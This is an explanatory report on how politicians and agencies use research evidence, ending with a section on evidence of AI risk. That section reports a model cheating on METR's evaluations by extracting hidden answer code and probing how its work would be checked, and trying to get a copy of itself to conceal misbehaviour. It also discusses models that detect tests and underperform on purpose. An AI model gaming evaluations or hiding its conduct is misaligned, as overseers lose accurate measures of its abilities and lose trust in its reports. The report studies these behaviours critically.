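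Being swayed by large effects is a bad habit, because small studies tend to overestimate effects. Suppose a policy raises test scores by 2 points, and a small study of it has a standard error (the typical size of its chance error) of 5 points. The study will find a statistically significant gain only if it overestimates the gain at nearly 10 points or more. If journals prefer significant results, the small studies that reach a politician will be the least accurate ones.

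Nakajima found a similar mixture of good and bad judgement among education policymakers. They preferred large studies, studies at several sites, and studies in places like their own, but gave correlational studies as much weight as experiments. The preference for similar places matches the official advice that Cartwright criticised as too vague.

American local officials did better in an online experiment that Daniel Bergan and colleagues describe in Good Authority's *Do policymakers listen to evidence or their own biases?* The 232 officials read strong or weak evidence about policies such as rent control and cash assistance. Strong evidence, from several large studies, raised their support by about one point on a seven-point scale. Weak evidence, from a single small study or an anecdotal report, barely changed it. These officials may have seemed more discerning than those in the European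 experiments because the strong and weak messages came from real sources and so differed in more than study design. They were also volunteers recruited from a database of more than 15,000 officials, and may have been unusually interested in research.

Training may help. In *How to Increase Demand for Evidence in Policymaking*, Pereira and Zelizer (2026) randomly assigned 150 local politicians in Germany, Switzerland and the United Kingdom to a two-hour online course on either citizens' assemblies or the use of evidence. The evidence course, adapted from European Commission materials, improved statistical literacy and made participants willing to pay more for evidence, but political constraints still affected how they used it. The researchers publicly registered the trial only in July 2026, about a year and a half after it ended, so the registration cannot show which outcomes they originally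 planned to measure.

### Politicians who moved towards the evidence

Two American researchers reached more hopeful conclusions than the Danish teams. Lee (2021), in *Do Policy Makers Listen to Experts?*, surveyed 690 state and local policymakers, split almost evenly between the parties. A random group read one sentence giving university researchers' conclusion about a disputed policy. The conclusions were that needle exchanges do not increase drug use, that genetically modified food is safe to eat, and that rent control does not increase the overall supply of affordable housing.

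Respondents moved towards the researchers' conclusions on genetically modified food and rent control by about half a step on a seven-point scale. The shift on needle exchanges was about half as large and could have been due to chance. Lee concludes that policymakers follow the evidence whether or not it suits their party. *Reproducing Do Policymakers Listen to Experts?* (Hicks, Bondi and colleagues, 2024) reran his code and obtained nearly identical results, which confirms his calculations but does not test the finding on new people.

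Lee's data also contain signs of partisanship. The statement about rent control was closer to Republicans' existing views. Among respondents who did not read it, about half of Republicans opposed the policy, compared with 13 per cent of Democrats. Reading it raised opposition by about 21 percentage points among Republicans but only about 5 among Democrats. Lee acknowledges in his appendix that his main results cannot rule out motivated reasoning. Some respondents already held the strongest possible view, so the survey could not record any further shift.

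Zelizer (2018), in *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?*, tested whether information changes what legislators do in public. In 2015, while a doctoral student, he worked as an unpaid intern for the veterans' caucus of a state legislature in the American South. He researched 16 pending bills and briefed about 75 legislators on four randomly chosen bills each. Each legislator received a one-page report on each bill and about 15 minutes of discussion. He reports in the Niskanen Center's *Policymakers Follow Informed Expertise* (2022) that for every 20 legislators he briefed, about one more publicly supported a bill by cosponsoring it.

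Legislators there shared offices, and in a second round in 2016 Zelizer examined whether the effect spread. A briefing affected the recipient's office-mate about 60 per cent as much as it affected the recipient. Christian Fong, interviewed in the same programme, found a related pattern in the US Congress. When a member joined a committee mid-session, colleagues who had often cosponsored that member's bills began voting with the member more often on the committee's subjects, by about four votes a session. Many politicians therefore seem to learn from a colleague who has studied the matter, without reading the evidence themselves.

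### Why the results conflict

Cost and controversy explain part of the difference between these results. Reminder letters and Wikipedia edits are cheap, and no party campaigns against them. Veterans' bills are popular with both American parties. A mayor who learns that reminder letters work can adopt them without contradicting anything she has told voters, but a Danish councillor who has spent years opposing private schools takes a bigger political risk by admitting that one performs better.

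But Lee's topics divided American politicians too, and his respondents still changed their views. They had an easier task than the Danes because someone else had already interpreted the data for them. A sentence stating the experts' conclusion is harder to misread than a table of raw counts, which people can misinterpret to fit what they already believe. This suggests that an agency could reduce misreading by publishing percentages and a plain conclusion, at least if politicians trust the agency.

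The studies also measured different things. Lee measured whether people moved towards the evidence, while the Danish teams measured the gap between people with opposing views. Both parties can move towards the evidence without the gap narrowing. Among Lee's respondents who did not read the researchers' conclusion, opposition to rent control averaged 0.35 for Democrats and 0.64 for Republicans on a scale from 0 to 1. Among those who read it, the averages were 0.41 and 0.75, so both parties were more opposed but no closer together. *More Accurate, But No Less Polarized* (Lee, Nyhan and colleagues, 2021) similarly found that American officials were better informed than the public but disagreed about facts along party lines just as much.

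Politicians also choose which evidence to look at. *The Politics of Evidence Selection* describes an experiment three weeks before Austria's 2024 parliamentary election. Researchers emailed 1,822 candidates links to two accurate briefings on the same proposal to cut benefits for immigrants. One explained that such cuts reduce immigration, and the other that they increase poverty among immigrants. Candidates of the far-right Freedom Party disproportionately clicked on the briefing that supported their position, while centrist candidates chose more evenly. Someone who reads only one of the briefings can end up with a one-sided view without believing anything false, which Parkhurst would call issue bias.

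### Emails to state legislators about AI

In *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*, Schiff and Schiff (2023) tested what makes politicians pay attention to AI policy. Working with a think tank, they emailed more than 7,300 offices of American state legislators. Some offices received a story, some received expert information, and a control group received only a description of the think tank. The emails also presented AI as a matter of either technological competition or ethics.

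Expert information raised engagement by 28 per cent compared with the control email, and stories raised it by 34 per cent. Schiff and Schiff had expected that expertise might matter more than usual in such a technical field, but they conclude that the two worked equally well. The competition and ethics versions also attracted similar interest, and LSE's *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (2024) reports that this was true regardless of party. Offices in more professional legislatures, and in states with less experience of AI policy, responded more to both stories and expert information.

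"Engagement" here means clicking on links to further material, and registering for or attending a webinar. These actions show that an office was interested enough to look further, but not that the legislator believed the information or even saw it, since a staff member may have clicked. The experiment also did not test whether politicians can tell a representative story from a misleading one. That matters for AI because a single striking incident may be poor evidence of how often such incidents happen.

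Schiff and Schiff ran the study in late 2021, about a year before the release of ChatGPT, when few legislators had taken a public position on AI. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2025) examines how American AI policymaking, which at first looked bipartisan, became divided along party lines. As legislators commit to positions on AI, they may respond to evidence more like the Danish councillors who read about private schools than the Brazilian mayors who heard about reminder letters. The emails also contained no evidence about catastrophic risks, so the results do not show how politicians would respond to a laboratory test in which an AI system did something dangerous.

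### What officials say gets in the way

Researchers have used surveys and interviews to ask officials why they do not use more research. Kathryn Oliver and colleagues reviewed such studies in 2014, most of them about health policy. The barriers officials reported most often were poor access to good, relevant research and research that arrived too late. The help they mentioned most often was collaboration with researchers.

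Later studies add other complaints. Gollust, Seymour and colleagues (2017), in *Mutual Distrust*, questioned state policymakers and health researchers in the United States and found that each group distrusted the other. In Mason's *Decision Making at the State and Local Level* (2016), Idaho officials said that science was only one element in their decisions. The People Lab's *What policymakers want* (2026) points out that a study may show whether a policy worked but leave out what it cost or how hard it was to run. A local manager choosing between two programmes needs all three kinds of information.

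The Brazilian experiment supports the complaint about access, since many mayors acted on the research once someone brought it to them. Hjort and colleagues leave open why mayors who value research enough to pay for it had not already looked for it. Perhaps the mayors did not know that it existed, or had no way to judge it when they found it.

The Danish councillors often misread the relevant numbers even though they all had them on the screen, so lack of access cannot explain the results. Few people notice their own motivated reasoning, and fewer would report it in a survey, so studies of barriers to using evidence probably underestimate it. Officials may also overlook practical obstacles until they try to use research. In *Increasing Demand for Evidence in Policymaking*, Pereira and Zelizer report that their course led politicians to rate the difficulty of finding academic partners as a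 bigger problem than before. A ministry that asks its staff what they need may therefore miss problems they have not yet encountered.

### From a changed mind to a law

Most of these experiments measured beliefs, clicks or survey answers, often within minutes of politicians seeing the evidence. Zelizer measured cosponsorship, which is a public act, but a cosponsored bill can still fail. One of the bills he explained to legislators would have stopped students in military training from losing part of a state scholarship for taking extra classes. The bill was easy to like, but it failed because the state could not spare the roughly half a million dollars it would have cost.

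A few experiments have measured outcomes closer to final decisions. In 2008 Daniel Butler and David Nickerson polled 10,690 people in New Mexico about the governor's spending proposals and gave a random half of the state's legislators the results for their own districts. Those legislators were much more likely to vote the way their constituents wanted. But the information was about public opinion, which can affect a legislator's chances of re-election more directly than a research finding can. The Brazilian and Spanish teams measured adopted policies, though only ones that a town hall could introduce cheaply without passing a law. A follow-up of 73 trials in American cities also examined adoption, where officials had already seen results from their own city.

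Randomised experiments on major laws are difficult because there are so few legislatures. Suppose researchers briefed legislators in 25 American states on the evidence for an AI law and did not brief those in the other 25. If a tenth of the states would pass the law anyway, and the briefing doubled that share, the researchers should expect about five laws in the first group and two or three in the second. Chance could easily produce such a difference. Legislators also talk across state lines, so the briefing might influence the comparison group too, which would make the briefing's effect look smaller than it was.

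Experiments also usually leave out the opposition. In Brazil, no company or lobbyist disputed the trials of reminder letters presented to the mayors. A regulator considering a restriction on tobacco, or on an AI system, would also hear from the manufacturer. For a more realistic test, researchers could give some politicians a finding alone and others the same finding with an industry rebuttal. They could then measure how much manufactured doubt reduces the effect of sound evidence, which they cannot learn from the tobacco archives.

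## Records of which research governments cite and adopt

Governments leave records of how they treat research over the years: the letters cities send to residents, the references in committee reports, and agencies' published replies to the public. These records cover far more decisions than an experiment could. But nobody assigned the evidence at random, so it is harder to tell whether it affected the decisions.

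### Trials that cities ran themselves

In *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (2024), DellaVigna, Kim and Linos followed up 73 randomised trials that 30 American cities ran between 2015 and 2019. The cities worked with the North American office of the Behavioural Insights Team, an organisation that applies psychology to public services. Each trial tested a "nudge", in this case a letter, postcard or online message worded to prompt people to do something, such as pay an overdue bill or apply for a tax deduction. On average, the nudges raised the share of people who did what the message asked by 1.9 percentage points, from about 15 per cent.

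Conditions for using the results were unusually good. The nudges were cheap, the evidence came from the city's own residents, and city staff had settled any legal or political objections before the trial. The team then gave each city a short, non-technical report and a presentation. Together, these conditions removed most of the obstacles that officials complain about in surveys and left little doubt about external validity. Yet when DellaVigna and colleagues contacted the departments from March 2021 onwards, they found that cities had adopted the tested change after only 20 of the 73 trials (27 per cent).

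Adoption varied little with how well the nudge had worked, but a great deal with whether the city had already been sending the letter or message before the trial:

| Trials | Adopted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No effect or a negative one | 4 of 16 | 25% |
| Improvement, not statistically significant | 6 of 24 | 25% |
| Statistically significant improvement | 10 of 33 | 30% |
| New communication | 6 of 52 | 12% |
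| Existing communication | 14 of 21 | 67% |

The researchers also asked 118 people, mostly academics and nudge specialists, to predict the results. DellaVigna and colleagues report in a summary for officials that the forecasters expected cities to adopt 47 per cent of the nudges that produced a significant improvement and 11 per cent of those that did not. The forecasters expected the adoption rate to be 11 percentage points higher for existing communications, but the actual difference was 55 points.

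Evidence could still have had a sizeable effect on adoption. Cities adopted the nudges from 10 of the 33 trials with a significant improvement and from 10 of the other 40, and the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference runs from about −15 to +26 percentage points. Among existing communications, cities adopted 90 per cent of the nudges with a significant improvement and 45 per cent of those without one. Given the totals in the table, those shares correspond to 9 of 10 trials and 5 of 11, which leaves only one adoption among the 23 new communications that had significantly improved the outcome. The numbers are small, but cities seem to have used evidence to choose the wording of letters they were going to send anyway.

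### Organisational inertia

DellaVigna and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to organisational inertia, an organisation's tendency to keep doing what its routines already provide for. To adopt a nudge, a city has to decide whether to send anything and what it should say. A yearly tax notice already has a budget and someone whose job is to post it, so the city only has to change the wording. A letter created for a trial has neither once the trial ends. Cities that did not adopt a new communication sent nothing at all afterwards, rather than choosing other wording.

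The researchers found almost the same gap for online messages, which cost next to nothing to send, so printing and postage cannot explain it. The gap also persisted when they compared trials within the same city, so it does not simply reflect a difference between well-run and badly run cities. But nobody randomly assigned which trials would use an existing letter, and a city may already send a letter because it considers the task important.

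Officials' own answers support this. The researchers surveyed staff from 25 trials that had found an improvement but led to no adoption, along with 45 officials from elsewhere. They asked which of seven kinds of help would do most to get a successful nudge adopted. Both groups said it would help most if decision-makers made it a priority, and rated reminders and stronger evidence as the least helpful. One respondent explained that evaluation was an "extra" on top of people's regular jobs, and that it became a lower priority if a manager did not expect it. Forgetting was apparently not the main problem, since in 14 of the 15 cases where staff said they remembered a trial's results, they remembered them correctly.

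If the cities had adopted every nudge that helped, and the effects had lasted, the trials would have improved outcomes by an average of 2.70 percentage points. On the same assumption, the changes they did adopt improved them by 0.89 points, about a third as much.

These results seem to conflict with the Brazilian experiment, in which hearing about other people's trials led some mayors to adopt tax reminder letters, but the two studies measured different things. Hjort and colleagues compared invited mayors with uninvited ones, so they could measure the effect of their information session. The American study had no comparison group of cities that ran no trials, so its 27 per cent adoption rate does not show how much the evidence changed what cities did. The audience may also matter, because a mayor can order a department to make time for a new letter, while the staff who ran the American trials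 often needed someone above them to do so.

DellaVigna and colleagues also looked for inertia in the Brazilian data. The mayors had seen a template letter with a deadline, a warning about fines and audits, and an appeal to social norms. In one model, an estimated 42 per cent of towns that already sent a letter adopted all three features because of the session, roughly ten times the rate of other changes. The estimate is very imprecise: its 95 per cent interval runs from almost nothing to more than 80 per cent. Nobody had asked the towns whether their letters predated the session, and a different model also fits the data well.

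### Which research each party cites

*Partisan Disparities in the Use of Science in Policy* (Furnas, LaPira and Wang, 2024) examines how political parties use research on subjects that divide them. It traces 424,199 references to scientific papers in congressional reports and hearings and in the publications of 121 ideological think tanks. The journal *Science* published the study in 2025. The share of these documents that cited any research rose from 5 to nearly 30 per cent between 1995 and 2020.

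Documents from committees under Democratic control were nearly 1.8 times as likely to cite research as those from committees under Republican control. When a committee passed from Republican to Democratic control, its documents contained on average 188 more citations in the following congressional term, so differences between committees' subjects do not explain the gap. Left-leaning think tanks were more than five times as likely to cite research as right-leaning ones.

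Distrust may partly explain the difference in citations. In a survey of about 3,500 people who work in American politics and government, 96 per cent of Democrats but only 64 per cent of Republicans at least partly trusted scientists to produce unbiased and accurate knowledge. The survey cannot show that distrust is a cause, however. Academics may also choose to study more questions that interest Democrats, which would give Republican staff less to cite.

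The two sides also cited different research on the same subject. In documents on weather, left-leaning think tanks tended to cite work on the economic costs of climate change, while right-leaning ones tended to cite work on past ice ages and on how plants respond to carbon dioxide. Every paper cited by either side could be sound, so this is another example of issue bias.

Only about 5 per cent of the papers were cited in documents from both sides. This figure is hard to interpret because it includes papers cited only once, which cannot have citations from both sides. *Bipartisan-cited science is rare, unevenly distributed, and disproportionately influential* (Furnas and Wang, 2026) therefore looks only at papers with at least two citations and finds that 6.70 per cent of them have citations from both sides. It compares this share with the overlap expected if party made no difference.

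To calculate that baseline, they labelled citations left or right according to who made them, then shuffled the labels at random. The shuffle kept each paper's number of citations and each side's total unchanged. They then counted how many papers had ended up with both labels. A simplified formula shows what affects the answer. If the left makes a share q of all citations, the chance that a paper with n citations gets at least one from each side is about:

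1 − qⁿ − (1 − q)ⁿ

If citations were random, a paper with two citations would have a 50 per cent chance of being cited by both sides if the sides cite equally often, but an 18 per cent chance if the left makes nine citations in ten. For the actual data, the overlap expected by chance was 14.08 per cent, and the real overlap was slightly less than half of that.

Party loyalty may not explain the whole shortfall. A think tank that cites the same paper in ten reports produces ten matching labels out of habit, and that habit will be counted as partisanship unless the shuffle keeps each organisation's citations together. Differences in subject matter do not seem to be the main cause, because the overlap was below the baseline in every field. It was about half the expected level in economics and energy, and only 20 to 25 per cent of it in computer science.

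Papers that both sides cited were older and much more prominent than papers that only one side cited. Scientists had cited the shared papers about 63 times as often as the average paper of the same field and age, compared with about 35 times for the others. Think-tank reports that cited shared papers also received about 37 per cent more citations in later policy documents, after the researchers adjusted for subject, year and organisation. Furnas and Wang stress that this is a correlation. A careful analyst may both choose well-known papers and write reports worth citing.

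### Comments on AI policy and information capture

Before a US federal agency makes a rule, it normally publishes a draft and invites public comment. It often seeks comments when it is only gathering information, too. The companies it regulates usually know the most about their own products and can pay experts to write at length. The legal scholar Wendy Wagner coined the term "information capture" for the influence such companies gain through the volume and technical complexity of their submissions. An agency that must consider everything it receives may lack the time and expertise to check it all, and smaller groups may be unable to reply.

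*Beyond Notice-and-Comment* (Holm and Goodwin, 2025) describes research consistent with this. Individuals tended to send mass comments with little new information, while organised interests sent enormous comments that seemed intended for "packing the record" in case of a later lawsuit.

Tran and colleagues looked for information capture in AI policy. They gathered 13,698 comments on 40 federal dockets (the public files for proposed rules or requests for information) and removed 10,452 attachments shorter than two pages, most of them from individuals. Removing duplicates and supplementary files left 2,664 comments. They used language models to extract the citations and checked samples by hand.

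Comments from universities contained 2.40 times as many citations as business comments of the same length. The ratio to businesses was 2.32 for civil society organisations, 2.15 for government bodies, 1.67 for trade associations and 0.62 for individuals. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses, which mostly cited websites. Trade associations cited laws and court cases at more than three times the rate of the firms they often represent. Tran and colleagues suggest that companies speak from experience and leave the legal references to their associations.

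Tran and colleagues conclude that the comments alone give little support to the idea of information capture. This finding is weaker than it sounds because Wagner's concern was volume, and the comparison was made at equal length. The data also left out supplementary files, which a company might use to overload the record. A company can also overwhelm an agency with internal test results that cite nobody. Tran and colleagues also point out that AI companies have large advantages in lobbying, the media and congressional testimony.

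Just over half of the 779 commenters in the study's analysis of self-citation cited their own organisation's work at least once, but 38 commenters, or 5 per cent of the total, made 54.8 per cent of these citations. Those 38 included 13 civil society organisations, 10 businesses, 9 universities and 6 trade associations. A regulator who wants to guard against information capture would therefore do better to check whose work a comment cites than to discount all comments from industry.

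Tran and colleagues also apply Pielke's typology. They treat businesses as issue advocates, and civil society organisations as honest brokers because those organisations cite many types of source. But a group can cite laws, websites and journal articles to argue for a single policy. Their data do not record which policies a comment supported, so the honest broker label is doubtful.

Studies of tobacco rules have looked more closely at the quality of sources. Tran and colleagues cite work by Natalie Hemmerich and others (2017), who found that opponents of US tobacco regulations relied more than supporters on sources without peer review and sources with conflicts of interest. The pattern was similar in a New Zealand consultation on e-cigarettes. *Use of supporting evidence by health and industry organisations in the consultation* reports that 37 per cent of the evidence cited by industry had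 passed peer review, compared with 64 per cent for health organisations. About 15 per cent of industry's sources had links to tobacco companies, compared with 4 per cent of health organisations'. However, 11 of the 18 tobacco-linked sources that industry cited had passed peer review, so a regulator who checked only for peer review would have missed most of them.

### Preprints as policy evidence

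A preprint is a paper that researchers post online before a journal or conference has reviewed it. Tran and colleagues found that 41.9 per cent of citations to research articles in the AI comments (1,867 of 4,451) were to papers that were still preprints when the comment arrived. No type of commenter relied on preprints significantly more than another, after allowing for comment length and differences between organisations. The share seems similar in AI policy documents, where preprints rose from 5 per cent of citations in 2015 to 40 per cent in 2024, according to research by Suh and Byrne that Tran and colleagues cite. Preprints made up no more than a few per cent of the papers cited in the congressional and think-tank documents that Furnas and Wang studied, which covered all subjects.

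AI researchers use preprints because review is slow, and a company may replace an AI system before a journal publishes a test of it. Officials who accept preprints will know more about current technology, but they have to judge the methods without a reviewer's help. Of the 921 different preprints in the comments, 401 (43.5 per cent) later passed peer review. Some of the rest are too recent to have passed, and some may never pass.

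If an agency admitted only peer-reviewed evidence, applying one of the tests in Executive Order 14303 as a strict condition, it would discard about two-fifths of the research citations it receives on AI. It still couldn't be sure the remaining work was reliable, since the psychology studies that failed to replicate in 2015 had all appeared in peer-reviewed journals. The agency would lose less evidence if it accepted preprints and asked for closer checks on any that a decision depends on, beginning with those from organisations that have a stake in the outcome. When businesses cited their own research, 64 per cent of it was preprints, compared with 38.5 per cent for universities, although Tran and colleagues present this comparison as exploratory.

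Their paper is a preprint, and a reviewer might have questioned some of its figures. The text refers to 40 dockets, but one of the regressions lists 26. The text also gives the ratio of research citations between universities and businesses as 7.84, while the accompanying chart gives 8.16. Neither discrepancy changes the main results.

### Comments that agencies cite but do not follow

A federal agency has to consider the comments it receives and respond to them. For decades, courts treated this requirement as part of judging whether a rule was arbitrary, but about ten years ago the Supreme Court described it as a procedural duty under the Administrative Procedure Act (Levin 2025, Yale Law Journal Forum). An agency that fails to answer an important objection may lose in court, so agencies have a reason to cite comments even when they disagree with them.

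In *Hearing, Not Heeding* (2026), Alexander Love examined 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023 to measure how often agencies' citations to comments came with a change to the rule. As Tran and colleagues report, about two-thirds came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often cited comments that they then rejected, particularly those from well-resourced groups. Love argues that they do this to build a record they can defend in court while keeping their freedom to decide. If so, many of these citations are a form of symbolic use.

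The Mercatus Center's *When Will They Listen?* reports a somewhat higher rate of change for rules with large economic effects, where agencies made changes on 42 per cent of the issues commenters raised. The two figures are not directly comparable, since one is based on citations and the other on issues. Agencies responded most readily to requests for clearer wording, making changes more than half the time. They wrote much longer replies to arguments about a rule's legal basis than to other comments but rarely changed the policy as a result, so the length of a reply is a poor guide to a comment's influence.

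Love's two-thirds does not measure the share of comments that agencies ignored. A group that supports a draft rule does not want the text to change, and its evidence may help the agency resist pressure to weaken the rule. Conversely, an agency may have planned a change before any comment recommended it.

### What citation counts miss

Research often influences policy without being cited. Statutes rarely cite journal articles, and conceptual use may leave no written trace. Holm and Goodwin note that organised interests also influence rules before the formal comment period begins. Conversations at that stage may leave no citations for researchers to count.

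The city study tracked what governments did rather than what they cited, but even it missed some influence. One department tested text-message reminders for hearings and dropped them, but later sent similar messages about penalty notices. DellaVigna and colleagues recorded such cases separately because they learned of them only when officials happened to mention them. This broader use was more closely related to the size of a trial's effect than adoption of the nudge itself was, which is another sign that the flat adoption rates understate how much officials learned from the results.

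Citations can also exaggerate influence. Staff may add references after a decision, or cite a study only to attack it, and most counts give these citations the same weight as citations of a study that changed someone's mind. Furnas and Wang acknowledge that the two parties may cite the same paper for different purposes, so some of the 6.70 per cent may not reflect agreement. The figure can also understate agreement. If a Democratic report and a Republican report cite different reviews that both found a solvent harmful, the count shows no overlap even though the reports rely on the same conclusion.

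Researchers can come closer to measuring influence by comparing what commenters asked for with the final rule. According to Tran and colleagues, studies that used computers to do this across many comments found weak associations at best. Even a strong association would not be conclusive, because a rule that matches a group's wishes does not prove that the group captured the agency, as the political scientist Daniel Carpenter has argued. For AI, the comparison is often impossible because many of the 40 dockets have not led to a regulation.

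## Tests, trials and forecasts as evidence of AI risk

The worst harms that people fear from advanced AI, such as an engineered epidemic or a loss of human control over AI systems, have not happened. Officials therefore cannot count cases, as Doll and Hill did when they tracked smoking and lung cancer deaths among British doctors. They have to rely on indirect evidence from tests of AI systems, experiments with people who use them, and forecasts.

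### A result that depended on how to score cheating

A model evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do or tends to do. Developers test their own systems, and so do government institutes and independent groups such as METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. METR's best-known measure is the "time horizon", the length of task that a system completes half the time. METR estimates it by giving the system more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a whole day. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* calls METR's graph of the results "Exhibit A" for the claim that AI capabilities are growing exponentially.

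In June 2026 METR (2026) published results for GPT-5.6 Sol, a new model from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. The model cheated more often than any other public model that METR had tested with the same set-up. In one task it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. In others it hid code in its early submissions to reveal how METR would check its work. METR calculated the time horizon under three scoring rules:

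| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

The same test runs therefore put the model's limit at anything from a day and a half of skilled work to almost seven working weeks.

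Suppose, for example, that a model attempts eight tasks that would each take a person 16 hours. It solves three honestly, fails two and cheats on three. If cheating counts as failure, the model has succeeded 3 times in 8, so its time horizon is below 16 hours. If cheating counts as success, it has succeeded 6 times in 8, and the horizon is above 16 hours. Leaving out the attempts where it cheated gives 3 in 5, which also puts the horizon above 16 hours but with less data. Once a model succeeds on more than half of even the longest tasks, analysts have to extend the curve beyond the task lengths they tested.

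The best way to score cheating on a test depends on what the test is for. A company that wants working software should count it as failure, but a regulator worried about hacking has some reason to count it as success, because a criminal doesn't care whether a system followed the rules. Someone has to judge how to count it before there is a number to report, just as pathologists had to judge the dioxin slides, which three sets of them read differently.

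METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. It still concluded that the model was not significantly ahead of the best existing systems on software and research tasks, and that it would not fully automate AI research. It based these conclusions on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other test scores that OpenAI had supplied.

Evaluations are most informative when a system succeeds, because success proves that it can do the task under at least some conditions. Failure is weaker evidence, since the system might have succeeded with different instructions or better tools.

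The US government made a decision about the same model before METR's figures were public. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), the company showed the government its plans and the models' capabilities before the launch and then, at the government's request, released the models first to a small group of trusted partners. Officials therefore relied at least partly on what the developer chose to show them.

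### When a model recognises a test

Suppose an AI system conceals mistakes from its users in 10 per cent of ordinary tasks, but recognises 80 per cent of tests as tests and behaves perfectly in those. Testers will observe concealment in only 2 per cent of cases. Running ten times as many tests would make their estimate more precise, but it would still be about 2 per cent. Unannounced visits exposed failures at British slaughterhouses, but it is hard to surprise a system that can tell an artificial task from a real one. Tests of ability can also mislead if a system recognises them and does worse on purpose when a high score would lead to restrictions.

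METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about the test environment, and OpenAI reported that in internal use the model had tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR found some reassurance in how openly the model misbehaved. It argued that if OpenAI could detect cheating and concealment, it would probably also detect worse tendencies, such as systematic attempts to gain power. METR said it could become more concerned if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection.

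This makes a clean result hard to interpret, because a later model that never misbehaves in tests may be safer or may be better at hiding misbehavior. METR thinks that telling these apart requires deep access to a company's internal systems, which testers do not normally get before a release. OpenAI did let METR read the model's raw chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before answering. This text helps only while it reflects what the model is doing. METR praised OpenAI for not training the model on it, since such training could teach a model to hide its intentions.

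### What testers may see and publish

Britain set up the first government institute for testing advanced AI in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025. Its American counterpart, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is part of the Commerce Department. Neither began with legal power to demand access to models, and both rely on agreements with developers. In August 2024 the American institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that covered access to major new models before and after release. Later that year the two institutes jointly tested a model from each company before its launch.

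Under a voluntary agreement, a developer can influence what an evaluation finds by deciding how many days the testers have, whether they get a version without safety filters, and whether they can read the model's reasoning. A three-day test may miss an ability that takes three weeks to bring out. An institute may also worry that criticising a developer too harshly will lose it access to the next model. The European Union's AI Act, by contrast, allows the European Commission to demand access to general-purpose models for evaluation.

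METR worked under similar limits. OpenAI gave it a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without safeguards, but METR had signed a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve its post. METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result. It also acknowledges that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that drew on private information, and it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

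### A trial with novices in a biology laboratory

A high score on a biology test does not show that an AI system would help an untrained person in a laboratory. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI gives such help in a randomised trial of 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had little or no laboratory experience. Of these, 76 could use the internet but not AI tools. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Because both groups had the internet, the trial measured marginal risk, the risk a technology adds beyond what existing tools already make possible.

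The participants worked for eight weeks on five tasks modelled on the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The tasks used a harmless virus. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI. Four people in the AI group (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6 per cent).

The partial results were more favourable to AI. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, most clearly in growing cells, where 68.8 per cent succeeded against 55.3 per cent of the other group. More of the AI group also reached each of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, except one. Because so few people had finished, Hong and colleagues combined the data from all five tasks in a statistical model, an analysis they had not planned in advance. They estimated that AI makes success at a typical task of this kind 1.42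 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

Someone who doubts that chatbots help people make weapons can read this as reassurance, but the trial would probably have missed a doubling of the odds of completing the core tasks. It had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting one. Hardly anyone completed those tasks, and AI made no measurable difference to that. The interval excludes a fivefold effect and probably rules out more than a 2.6-fold improvement, but it is compatible with a doubling.

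As with the solvent study, the two readings lead to opposite decisions under different standards of evidence. A regulator that must prove that AI increases the danger has not done so, and neither has a developer that must prove that its product raises novices' success by no more than half.

For the core tasks as a whole, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success 1.32 times as likely, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. If 66 of every 1,000 novices would succeed with the internet alone, about 87 would succeed with AI, but the number could be from 46 to 155. Whether 21 more successes per 1,000 novices matter depends on how many people would misuse the skill, which no trial can measure.

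A larger trial would help. Before this one, the researchers expected 18.8 per cent of the internet group and 40.4 per cent of the AI group to complete the core tasks, so they judged that about 75 people per group would be enough. With a success rate of 6.6 per cent, they would have needed roughly 350 per group for a 90 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of that rate.

Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. A real project would be harder because it would also involve obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, which the participants did not have to do. But 40 per cent of the AI group never uploaded an image for the AI to examine, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. People with more training or more practice with AI might benefit more. In Cartwright's terms, the trial measured the average effect among people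 who may have lacked some of the support factors.

The trial also tested models from mid-2025. OpenAI released GPT-5 while the trial was still running, and GPT-5.6 four months after the results came out. If newer models give better advice, the upper limit of 2.62 no longer applies to them, and the trial's data cannot show how much higher the limit is now. Randomised trials rank near the top of the evidence hierarchy, but the results of any trial this slow will apply to models that developers have since replaced.

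Officials have had to decide with even less evidence. In July 2024, when most published experiments had compared written plans, the US Commerce Department considered whether to restrict models that anyone can download and modify. It decided that the evidence did not justify restrictions and recommended that the government monitor the risks. The department treated a lack of proof as a reason to wait, but left open the option of acting later.

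### Two forecasts of how soon

Forecasts are attempts to estimate the abilities of systems that nobody has built yet, which tests and trials cannot measure. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts, along with "superforecasters" who did very well in earlier forecasting tournaments. In April and May 2026 it asked them about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as a commercial system that beats the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that happened, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

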